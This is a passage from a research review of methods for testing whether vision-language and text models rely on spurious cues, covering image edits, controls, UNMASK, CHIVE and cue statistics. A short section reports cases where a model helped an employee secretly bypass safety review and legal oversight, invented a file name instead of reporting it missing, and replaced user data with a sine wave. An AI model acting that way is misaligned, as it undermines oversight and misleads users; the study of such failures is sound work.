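4. People discard poor results.

This produced 1,387 edited images from 757 photos. The models answered yes-or-no questions about three kinds of object. The first kind, like the skis, is in both versions. The second is in neither version but often accompanies the replaced object, as a snowboard might accompany a person. The third is the new object, which is only in the edited version. Here are the results for five of the nine models:

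| Model | Accuracy on objects in both versions | Accuracy on objects in neither | New objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1% → 75.5% | 91.0% → 92.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% → 73.8% | 87.4% → 87.7% | 21.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0% → 85.6% | 75.2% → 85.4% | 7.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9% → 86.4% | 81.1% → 82.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% → 68.2% | 97.6% → 98.1% | 27.3% |

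The arrows run from the original photo to the edited one. All nine models got worse at recognising objects that were still there, by 1.8 to 8.1 points, and better at rejecting absent objects, by 0.2 to 10.2 points. We would expect both changes if models rely on companion objects. Most of the changes are small, but the test covers ordinary pairs of objects, whereas SpuriVerse starts from errors and keeps only cues with large effects.

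Xu and colleagues call the last column a hallucination rate, although it counts objects that the models missed. It also has no comparison image, so it can't isolate reliance on a cue. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 27.3% of the new objects, but it also missed 30% of the companion objects in the untouched photos. The model seems to answer "no" readily, so its result is a poor basis for the team's suggestion that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations.

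Inpainting is meant to keep the rest of the photo fixed, but the widened outline may cover part of the skis, or the generator may blur their edges. Either would lower accuracy in the first column even if the model doesn't rely on the person. The team acknowledges this risk. As a check, they used CLIP to score the repainted areas, and similarity to the old object fell from 26.5 to 22.4 while similarity to the new one rose from 20.6 to 27.5. These scores confirm that the object was replaced, but not that the skis stayed intact. This problem is less likely to affect the second column, because a badly painted patch has no obvious way of helping a model notice that a snowboard is missing.

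Replacing an object also makes two changes at once, because the bear brings its own associations. Removing the umbrella would be cleaner, but its shadow has to go too, and the generator has to fill in whatever was behind it. If it fills the gap with a bright sun, the edit removes the cue but also strengthens the core feature.

### Drawing scenes with a program

A program that draws scenes gives the most control. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 templates for visual puzzles. Each starts from a list of objects with their positions, labels and values. One routine draws the picture from the list, and another computes the answer. To make a variant, the program changes one entry and runs both routines again. The rest of the picture stays the same, there are no traces of editing, and the answer key is correct if the code is correct.

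Writing the templates takes most of the work, and each new pair after that takes almost none. But most scenes made this way are simple diagrams, and a model that misreads an umbrella in a crowded photo may read a drawing of one correctly.

More realistic rendering makes human checks necessary again. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) rendered household objects from 3D models and computed where each part should appear in the image. The computed box was in the wrong place for 24 of 150 parts, and these errors were discovered only when the boxes were drawn on the images.

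The four approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Held fixed | What can leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing photos | Only what the tester matches | Size, lighting, setting, viewpoint | A large labelled collection |
| Two generated scenes | Question, answer and most of the description | Anything the description leaves open | A few cents per image, plus human checks |
| One edited region | Most of the photo | Seams, leftover shadows, damage to nearby objects | Rejected edits and human checks |
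| Scenes drawn by a program | Everything but the changed element | Very little | Programming each type of scene |

### Checking the variants

After a cue edit, the tester has to confirm that the cue is gone, that the answer still holds, and that nothing else relevant has changed. An object detector or a quick look can confirm that the umbrella is gone. To check the answer, the tester needs people to answer the question without seeing the key. The last check is the hardest because the tester has to decide what counts as relevant. It helps to compare how large, bright and unobstructed the core feature is in the two versions, side by side.

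Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, set a high standard for the second check. They studied images that conflict with what is usual, such as a peacock with three legs, and tested whether worked examples in the prompt help models answer from the image. Two people answered the question about each image without knowing the intended answer. The team kept an image only if both chose that answer and approved the image's quality, and never overruled a disagreement. The edited images fared very differently depending on what was changed:

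| Property changed | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 38.5% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 36.4% |
| All | 936 | 54.5% |

At these rates, one usable image takes about 1.1 attempts for a sign and 2.7 for an animal's legs. Some images were rejected for blur or ambiguity, but Wang and colleagues think that generators, too, may favour familiar arrangements. If so, stronger associations will be harder to break in an image, and builders who give up after a few attempts will lose some of the cues they most want to test.

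Having a model check the edits is cheaper but riskier, because a model biased towards two-legged peacocks may miscount the legs in an edited image. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used models to plan and check photo edits meant to change the correct answer. Of 5,079 candidates, 86.6% passed a first check of the edit and 58.3% passed all the filters.

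Their results also suggest that the edited photos were easier than the originals. All eight models for which they give separate scores did better on the edited photos. DeepSeek-V4.1, for example, scored 79.6% on the edited photos and 54.4% on the originals. The editor may have made the changed detail unusually conspicuous, or some of the original answer keys may have been wrong. In either case, a tester who compared the two sets would find a large difference that had nothing to do with a misleading cue.

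Some bad edits remain even after filtering. In *RePair*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked 800 edits that had passed their filters, half of them images and half captions, and found just over 92% valid. In the faulty images, the editor had typically changed things it was meant to leave alone. To limit this, the team made three versions of each edit and used a model to pick the one closest to the original. A benchmark builder could do the same, preferably with a model unrelated to those under test.

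### Controls for the editing itself

Even a flawless-looking edit may change a model's answer just because the image was edited. To measure this, the tester makes an *unrelated edit of similar size*. If the photo also contains a beach bag about as large as the umbrella, the tester can remove the umbrella from one copy and the bag from another. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time on the original, 90% without the umbrella and 60% without the bag. The fair comparison is between the two edited copies, which puts the umbrella's effect at 30 percentage points instead of 40.

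Zhu and colleagues ran this control on five models, comparing edits that changed the correct answer with edits of the same size that did not:

| Model | Changed its answer after a relevant edit | Changed its answer after an irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% |
| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% |

GPT-5-mini changed its answer after two in five of the irrelevant edits, so a changed answer after a single cue edit is weak evidence that the model relies on the cue.

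A second control is to pass the unedited image through the same generator. Generated images have their own textures and smoothness, and a model may do better or worse on them than on photos. Wang and colleagues therefore had Gemini recreate the ordinary photos before comparing them with the edited ones. This is a better comparison than the one in Causal-HalBench, which compares untouched photos with partly synthetic ones. It is still imperfect, because in the colour task the ordinary images went through Gemini once and the edited images twice. An exact control would also put the ordinary images through an edit that changes nothing important.

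With this control in place, 16 worked examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model by 27.2 points on the edited images and only 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. The model could evidently detect many of the unusual details but had been answering based on what such images usually show. Image quality can't easily explain the gain, because the images were the same with and without the examples.

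The generator control doesn't help if the two sets have different correct answers. In the direction task, every edited object faced up or down, and every ordinary one faced front, back, left or right. A smaller Qwen3-VL model scored 93.3% on the ordinary images and 45.9% on the edited ones. The team points out that they can't tell how much of this gap comes from the model's expectations about particular objects and how much from a general difficulty with "up" and "down".

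A third control is a *run without the image*. If a model picks "heavy rain" from the question and options alone, something in the wording leads it to that answer, and the umbrella in the picture may have little effect. The question may even mention the cue. For example, a question about the weather around "the woman with the umbrella" still mentions the umbrella after it has been removed from the picture.

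Sattigeri asked models what a robot should do with an object, such as push or pull it. When the prompt named the relevant part, the name was enough to determine the action for all 19 objects. GPT-5 got 13 right with the image and 17 without it, so its score is no evidence that it used the image. By contrast, when the prompt gave both the part's name and its location, GPT-4o mini got 16 right with the image and 9 without it. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the test had 19 objects and one answer to each prompt.

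GroundBench also has a test it calls counterfactual, which keeps the image but asks about a different part of the object. GPT-5 gave the action for the new part in 86% of 74 cases. But a model may also be able to infer the action from the new part's name, and Sattigeri did not repeat this test without the image.

Removing the image can also reveal a model's default answers. In the direction task, Wang and colleagues replaced each image with a short caption that named the object but not its direction, such as "A girl carrying an umbrella". From the captions alone, the smaller Qwen3-VL model still got 42.1% of the ordinary items right, compared with 16.7% for guessing, but only 2.7% of the edited ones.

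### VisualFLIP and the complementary test

VisualFLIP consists entirely of answer edits, which catch models that pass cue edits by ignoring the image. It has 687 pairs of images, each with one question that has a different correct answer for each image. The templates supplied 515 pairs, and the other 172 come from mathematics problems whose diagrams were altered with an image generator. The edits change the number of objects, a visible property, a position or a rule. For example, adding a dot to a die changes the answer to a question about the total.

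Zhu and colleagues report two measures for 24 models. *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model gets both images right. The *Collapse Rate* shows how often a model sticks to one answer when it should change it:

Collapse Rate = pairs with one right answer that the model repeats for both images / pairs with at least one right answer

The denominator leaves out pairs that the model can't solve at all. Here are the results for GPT-4o, SpuriVerse's source model, and some models from 2026:

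| Model | Accuracy per image | Pair accuracy | Collapse Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 46.9% | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 67.4% | 52.5% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.3% | 80.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% |

We can work out from these figures how often GPT-4o repeated itself. It got exactly one image right in 2 × (46.9 − 23.3) ≈ 47% of the pairs, and at least one right in about 70%. About half of the latter, roughly 36% of all pairs, were collapses. The same calculation gives about 5% for GPT-5.5.

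Kimi K2.6 has the lowest Collapse Rate but solves well under half of the pairs. Its answers nearly always change with the image, but often to a wrong one. Collapse Rate also makes models that run out of space before answering look better than they are, because an empty answer never counts as a repeat.

When a model collapses, it may have repeated its answer because it relied on a misleading cue or because it didn't notice the change. The second explanation probably accounts for many cases, because models collapsed less often when Zhu and colleagues changed more elements of the picture at once. GPT-4o's poor results were on diagrams, but they suggest that failure to see, rather than reliance on a misleading cue, could also explain its errors in SpuriVerse.

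Results can also depend on whether the variants share a conversation. The main test showed the two images in separate conversations, and Qwen3.6-Plus had a Collapse Rate of 6.8%. When both images appeared one after the other in the same conversation, it repeated its first answer in 39.2% of the relevant cases. The two rates are defined slightly differently, but testers should still use a fresh conversation for each variant.

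Recent models score lower on edited photos than the best models do on VisualFLIP. In the test by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3.8 was right on 72.1% of the originals, 79.3% of the edited photos, and both versions in 57.6% of the pairs. Low pair accuracy alone is weak evidence that models take shortcuts, although the team interprets it that way. If success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect the model to get both right in 0.721 × 0.793 ≈ 57% of pairs, almost exactly the observed figure.

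Combining the two kinds of edit is more informative. With four versions of a scene, three simple ways of answering "sunny or rainy?" give different patterns:

| What the model goes by | Sun, no umbrella | Sun, umbrella | Rain, no umbrella | Rain, umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| The umbrella | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Nothing (always "sunny") | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

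SpuriVerse's image test covers only the first two columns. These are enough to detect whether a model relies on the umbrella, but not to distinguish a model that uses the sky from one that always answers "sunny".

### From the new scene back to the original error

A well-controlled experiment on new scenes shows that umbrellas can mislead a model about the weather, but not that the umbrella caused the error on the original photo. That photo may also have had wet pavement, a grey sea and a very small patch of sunlight, any of which could have led to the same answer.

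In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 47% of the new cue-present images right, a far higher share than it got right among the original photos. Selection accounts for much of this gap, but the cue was often not enough to mislead the model in a simple scene. Where a cue did contribute to the original error, it may have done so only in combination with clutter or a core feature that was hard to see.

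The direct test is to edit the original photo. Liu and colleagues do this with errors made by CLIP-style search systems. When a search for someone playing chess alone returned a photo of several players, they edited the photo to show only one. They made this answer edit to produce training data, but the same approach would work for a cue edit. The tester would ask the model several times about each of three photos: the original, a copy without the umbrella and a copy without the beach bag. If the model is right 2 times out of 20 on the original, 15 times without the umbrella and 3 times without the bag, the umbrella almost certainly contributed to the error.

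If removing a cue doesn't fix the error, the result is harder to interpret. The umbrella and the wet pavement may each suggest rain strongly enough to cause the error alone. Removing only one would then leave the error in place, and a tester who tries them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both together as well avoids this mistake. In SpuriVerse, GPT-4o had to name two cues for each error, so a tester would already know which pair to try first.

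## Experiments on text: editing the words that may mislead a model

Testing the original failure is much easier with text than with photos. A tester can change one word in a prompt the model got wrong and leave the rest unchanged. Unlike a photo edit, this leaves no seams or shadows. A short program can check that the word is gone, and asking the model the same question 30 times costs little.

It is hard to edit a cue without also changing the meaning of the text. Removing "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning, and changing "never" to "rarely" weakens it. A longer rewrite may change the tone, length and emphasis along with the cue. UNMASK, a system from August 2026, looks for cues in the statistics of a labelled dataset, while CHIVE, from the same month, starts from strange answers to real prompts.

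### UNMASK: from word patterns to edits

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK for text classifiers. It has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One such rule is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negative words, such as "not", "never" or "can't". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rules against the examples, and GPT-4o repairs the faulty ones.
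2. A program tests whether each rule goes with a label in 70% of the examples, then repeats the test on the other 30%. A rule survives only if it raises the odds of the label at least 1.5 times in both samples, after a correction for the number of rules tried.
3. A screen for reliance looks at texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. If the classifier chooses the cue's usual label more often on these than on texts without the cue, the rule goes on to the next step.
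4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue and keep the correct label. The program runs the rule again to confirm that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing which label it should have. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
5. The classifier labels both versions, and the program measures

shift = P(cue's usual label | edited text) − P(cue's usual label | original text)

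UNMASK confirms a cue if the average shift is a statistically significant fall of more than three percentage points.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran this on 5,000 examples from MNLI. GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, which came down to 172 after repairs and the removal of duplicates. UNMASK then kept the ten that scored best on a mix of strength, precision and coverage. The model calls for a full run cost about $10. The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa. These six cues show the range:

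| Cue | Label it suggests | Odds ratio | Average shift on BERT | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implies | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Leaves open | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negative word in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 points | BERT |
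| Absolute words such as "all" and "never" with opposite meanings in the two sentences | Contradicts | 8.1 | −10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false. Of the pairs that match the last cue, 83% are contradictions, compared with about a third of the other pairs. But the cue with the largest shift has one of the smaller odds ratios, and the last cue is the only one that failed on both models.

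BERT may well rely on the last cue, even though that cue failed the test. Its average shift was 7.4 points, more than for the fourth cue in the table, which passed. But UNMASK had only 27 usable pairs of texts for the last cue, compared with 421 for negative words. The test would have needed about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

All ten cues passed the reliance screen for both models, so only the edits distinguished among the cues. The screen compares existing texts, so it has the same weakness as SpurLens's comparison of existing photos.

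### What a shift in the prediction can include

UNMASK edits texts for which the cue's usual label is correct, so a negative shift means that the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. SpuriVerse tests the reverse case, in which the cue points to a wrong answer and lowers the model's accuracy. An eight-point shift in probability will rarely change the model's answer.

It also means that a flawed edit can make a model seem to rely on a cue when it doesn't. A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that 45 had kept their label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits did change the label, and BERT's probability for the old label dropped from 90% to 10% on each of them, the average shift would be −8 points even if BERT relied on no cue. That is about the same as the measured shift for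 negative words.

RoBERTa classified the same edited texts, and its probabilities moved by less than three points on three cues that BERT relied on. If those edits had changed the correct labels of many texts, the probabilities of RoBERTa, the stronger model, should have shifted too, so BERT's shifts on these cues are probably genuine. For the six cues where both models' probabilities shifted, changed labels could explain part of the shift. An unrelated edit of similar size would have helped to settle this, but UNMASK doesn't include one.

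One small published edit changed four of the ten rules from true to false at once. The original premise says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis says that neither may, because no one knows the style. GPT-4o removed "all" twice from the premise and changed the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The two sentences still contradict each other, but if BERT's prediction shifts, any of the four patterns could be responsible. The hypothesis also still contains a negation, "cannot", which the rule misses because the word isn't on its list of 21.

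Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that removing several cues together exaggerates the effect of each. They measured this on a second task, judging whether online comments are toxic. Interjections had a significant effect, a shift of 24 points on BERT, when the edits removed all the known cues in a comment together, but not when they removed only the interjections.

In the same task, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest shift of any cue, 67 points. These insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, which would make them a core feature. UNMASK can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious.

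### No confirmed cues for sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two collections of film reviews, where they expected it to confirm nothing. It found ten patterns in each, mostly lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible". Thirteen of the 20 appeared often enough to test with edits, and BERT relied on none of those 13. The average shifts were 0.3 and 0.7 points.

They conclude that the edits work as a safeguard, because sentiment words express what the task measures. It is reassuring that rewriting a text does not in itself lower BERT's confidence in its answer, at least in this task. But BERT may still use words like "terrible" when they are present. An edit that removes "terrible" must keep the review negative, so other words have to carry the same opinion, and BERT can use those instead. The test shows only that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words. The result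 also comes from a single training run of one model.

### The gain on HANS

If the confirmed cues are real, training BERT to rely on them less should help on HANS, where overlapping words often suggest the wrong answer. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several training methods that use the rules to balance the data or to discount what the cues alone can predict. The best one raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary MNLI data by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points.

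This supports the finding that BERT relied on overlap, but it is not strong evidence that UNMASK had picked the right cues. With a slightly simpler training method, UNMASK's rules gave a gain of 11.4 points. Ten single words, chosen only for how strongly they correlated with a label, gave a gain of 8.1 points in one run. A list of single words can't capture the overlap between two sentences, so much of the gain doesn't seem to depend on identifying the right cue.

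### CHIVE: from strange answers to edits

UNMASK needs a labelled dataset, but most requests to chatbots are open-ended and have no labels. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) introduces CHIVE, which starts from the model's behaviour instead. Its prompts come mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and has another model apply the same question to them. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

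In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum function takes two parameters, "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by the first, rounds down, and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong.

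This is a clear example of a cue edit. Parameters called "max" and "min" usually mark the limits of a range, but the names don't affect what the program does, so changing them doesn't change the correct answer. The effect is 83 percentage points, with a standard error of about seven. Unlike SpuriVerse's image test, this experiment used the prompt that produced the original error.

The investigator's other edits narrowed down the cause:

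| Version of the prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original ("max", "min") | 87% |
| Parameters named "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Parameters named "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Only "max" renamed ("a", "min") | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed ("max", "offset") | 7% |
| Parameters named "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
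| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

The rest of the script evidently doesn't matter. The error depends on the two names together, and changing either one nearly removes it. If the investigator had renamed only "max", it could easily have concluded that this name alone caused the error.

The written explanation is less reliable than the measurements. The investigator recorded that it had refuted the idea that Gemma was not mentioning a bug in order to be helpful, yet asking for bugs halved the error rate. The names are clearly the main cause, but they may not be the only one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and they use only the measured changes as answers in their benchmark.

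### Cut-offs, filters and cost

Each item in that benchmark is a claim that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues leave out edits with measured changes in between, because chance could easily put them on the wrong side of the 30-point threshold.

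A false claim therefore doesn't mean that the edit had no effect. If the true effect is 25 points, a comparison of 30 answers with 30 others will show 15 points or less about one time in five. The original rate is also slightly too high on average, because it comes from the same 30 answers in which the investigator noticed the behaviour. The 50-point cut-off is more than large enough to allow for this overestimate.

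Three filters then remove unsuitable claims:

- *Vague causes.* A model judges whether the explanation names a concrete mechanism. It rejects, for instance, a claim that a story's hero gets a certain name when several unrelated details appear together.
- *Effects that don't repeat.* An agent makes the edit again from a short description of it. If the effect depended on the exact wording of the first edit, it will probably disappear.
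- *Confounded edits.* A model that doesn't know the result compares the two prompts and flags any edit that changed more than one thing. In long prompts, the investigator sometimes makes extra changes by accident.

For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 passed all three filters. The filter for vague causes removed the most, and the other two each removed about a tenth of the claims that reached it. Repeating an edit in different words is an especially good check for text, because it helps show whether the effect comes from the idea behind the edit or from one particular phrasing. But the filters also favour causes that fit into a sentence, so the surviving claims probably make models look easier to explain than they are.

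An investigation costs about $1.90 in calls to Claude, not counting the cost of running the model under study. A set of 4,714 prompts cost about $3,300.

The experiments catch mistakes that even a strong model makes when it only reads the conversations. For the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 read Gemma's conversations and predicted whether each edit would matter. It was right for 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The false claims are plausible because each comes from an idea the investigator thought worth testing. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the predictions.

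### A safety case, and behaviour without a spurious cue

CHIVE can also investigate harmful behaviour. In one case, a model helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to a line in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A developer might add such a line just to make the answers livelier. A test that varied only the employee's request would not have revealed this cause.

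Not everything that CHIVE finds is a spurious cue. One model invented a file name because a badly chosen instruction demanded "NO other text" beyond the requested output, which kept it from saying that the file was missing. Without that instruction, it pointed out the missing file. Another model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when it converted code to MATLAB. This was apparently a general tendency, since it did the same with other MATLAB prompts.

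In a third case, a user wanted an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B described the leader as seeking peace in 29 of 30 answers, but in only 3 of 30 when the investigator replaced his name with a fictional one. Wilson's name misled the model in a sense, but it did so by bringing in true information that the user had asked the model to set aside.

CHIVE looks for unexpected behaviour, which isn't always an error. To turn its findings into a benchmark of misleading cues, a builder would have to pick the cases with a clear correct answer and write an answer key for them. These cases would include the function with the misleading names, but not a story with an odd plot.

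### Edits that change two things at once

An edit can be exact and still be confounded. *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026) describes an example. Before each multiple-choice question, the prompt included a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. Three models chose that answer 64 to 68 points more often than on the same questions without the sentence, and the test is sound up to this point.

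The next experiment tested whether the models' explanations of their answers also drew on the expert's opinion. To keep the answer fixed, the prompt recorded that the model had chosen, say, option B. The sentence about the expert named B in one version and C in the other. Changing this one letter changes both which option the expert favours and whether the expert agrees with the answer. The paper acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two changes.

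A third wrong option would solve this. If the recorded answer is B, the tester can compare an expert who favours C with one who favours D. Both disagree with the recorded answer, so any difference in the model's response comes from which option the expert names. The general precaution is to list everything that differs between two versions, including how the cue relates to the rest of the prompt.

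Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of everything after it. In an early experiment on the models' internal activity for the same paper, this shift produced an apparent effect, which vanished when a neutral passage of the same length replaced the cue.

### Having one model edit and another judge

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reducing a model's reliance on a known cue while the model is in use. The method makes a version of the input for each value of the cue and averages the model's predictions. This required editing both a simple cue and one spread through the whole text.

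The simple cue was the user's opinion, placed at the end of a maths solution that the model had to grade. The user thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure. Matton and colleagues tested six open models without any extra training, and measured how often a model rated a correct solution above an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The models averaged 95% when most of the opinions were right and 11% when most were wrong. After averaging over all three opinions, the figure was 61%, so the models could barely grade the solutions and had mostly been following the user. Because a program can swap the opinions exactly, nothing else can explain the difference.

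The diffuse cue was gender in short biographies, which the models had to sort into attorneys and paralegals. Gender shows up in pronouns, titles, first names and even e-mail addresses. For this, Matton and colleagues used an edit-and-judge procedure:

1. Claude Opus changes every sign of the person's gender and leaves everything else alone, including awkward phrasing. It may also reply that the edit isn't possible.
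2. Claude Sonnet judges the result. It sees only the original, the rewrite and the intended gender.
3. If the rewrite fails, Claude Opus corrects it once, and Claude Sonnet judges it again.
4. A program checks that the text has changed, that the remaining signs of gender match the target, that the length is between 0.75 and 1.3 times the original, and that the text contains neither a profession word nor a banned substitute for one.
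5. Matton and colleagues discard anything that still fails.

The procedure needs few resources and catches obvious mistakes, but the two Claude models may overlook the same subtle ones. UNMASK reduces this risk by using a checker and an editor from different developers. Discarding failed edits also removes the biographies in which gender is hardest to separate from the rest of the text, and these may be the ones where it matters most.

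Matton and colleagues note that the versions may still differ in length, fluency or phrasing. As with images, a tester could measure this by also passing each biography through the editor without changing the gender.

### Starting from failures or from data statistics

CHIVE and UNMASK would each miss most of what the other finds. UNMASK could easily express "the function has parameters named max and min" as a rule. But it would first need a labelled dataset in which those names go with a particular answer, and Gemma probably learned the association from ordinary code during training. CHIVE would seldom detect a model's reliance on shared words, because overlap mostly suggests the right answer in ordinary sentence pairs, leaving nothing unexpected to flag.

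| Kind of cue | CHIVE (starts from failures) | UNMASK (starts from data statistics) |
|---|---|---|
| Usually leads to the right answer | Likely to miss it | Can find it |
| Learned outside the labelled dataset | Can find it | Misses it |
| Depends on tone, topic or an ambiguous phrase | Can find it | Misses it unless a rule can capture it |
| Affects few of the answers to any one prompt | Misses it below 30% | Can find it if the average shift is large enough |
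| Rare in the data | Finds it only if a sampled prompt contains it | Has too few examples to test |
| Misleads the investigator as well | Likely to miss it | Can find it from the labels |

Some cues are hard to capture with a rule. Gemma was asked for a short script to introduce a story whose ambiguous headline said that a television star "gave the crew more than expected", and it wrote about secret donations to charity. When the investigator changed "crew" to "fans", the script no longer mentioned charity. The cue is one reading of the whole phrase, and a rule that looked for "crew" would match many unrelated texts.

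UNMASK can also miss cues that are easy to express. On the toxic comments, its ten rules covered six of the eight groups of people that the dataset's annotators had marked, but missed men and women. In one of the six parts of a collection of answers that people had ranked, UNMASK found no cues from 95 candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether that part has no cues or only cues that their rules can't express.

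The effects also differ in size. The nine cues that UNMASK confirmed on BERT shifted the prediction by 7 to 15 points on average, and CHIVE would count a change that small as no effect. But an average of ten points over hundreds of texts could come from a small shift in all of them or a very large shift in a few. CHIVE looks for prompts with very large effects and doesn't show how common they are.

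SpuriVerse has the same blind spots as CHIVE because it also starts from failures. It can't contain a cue that GPT-4o relied on only when the cue led to the right answer. Benchmark builders who work with text could combine CHIVE's approach with UNMASK's. They could turn a cause CHIVE has found into a rule, such as parameter names that suggest a range the code doesn't keep to, and run it over a large collection of programs. The matches would show how often the cue occurs and supply new test items. They could also use UNMASK's rules to find texts in which a confirmed cue points to the wrong answer, and use those texts as the benchmark.

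## How large an effect confirms a cue

SpuriVerse confirms a cue if any of three models gets at least three more images right, out of ten, without the cue than with it. Every measured effect is partly due to chance, so this test will sometimes confirm a cue that has no effect and miss one that has a large effect.

### How often a harmless cue passes

Suppose that the umbrella makes no difference, so a model has the same chance p of being right on every image. Let X be the number of cue-absent images it gets right and Y the number of cue-present images. The umbrella passes if X − Y is at least 3, and the chance of this is

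P(pass) = sum over x of P(X = x) × P(Y ≤ x − 3)

When p is 0.5, the calculation is simpler because each right answer without the umbrella and each wrong answer with it is as likely as a coin landing heads. X + (10 − Y) then behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses. The umbrella passes if that number is 13 or more, which happens 13.2% of the time.

SpuriVerse gives each cue three chances, because any one of three models can confirm it. If the models' results are independent,

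P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − P(pass))³

| True accuracy, with or without the cue | One model passes | At least one of three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.2% | 34.5% |
| 80% | 7.8% | 21.7% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 8.7% |

If none of the 194 candidate cues had any effect, we would expect about 67 to pass at 50% accuracy and 42 at 80%. But 124 passed, so chance alone can't explain the result.

The 70 failures limit how many of the 124 are likely to be false. At 50% accuracy, 65.5% of harmless cues fail. If every failure was a harmless cue, there were about 70 / 0.655 ≈ 107 harmless cues among the candidates, and about 37 of them passed. At 80% accuracy, the same calculation gives 19 passes. We should expect at most 19 to 37 false cues, depending on accuracy, or 15% to 30% of the benchmark. The real number is probably lower, since some of the 70 failures must have been genuine cues that failed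 by chance.

This calculation can't identify which cues are false, because a harmless cue that passes by luck can produce the same result as a genuine one, although a gap of eight images is much less likely to occur by luck than a gap of three. It also counts only cues with no effect. If a cue lowers every model's accuracy from 80% to 70%, each model has a 22% chance of showing a gap of three images, and at least one of three independent models will do so 52% of the time. The 124 cues probably include many whose true effect is well below 30 points.

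### Models that make the same mistakes

The three models are not independent. If they always gave identical answers, the second and third would add no further chance of a false positive, and the rate would stay at 13.2% or 7.8%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer and that accurate models do so more often than less accurate ones. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

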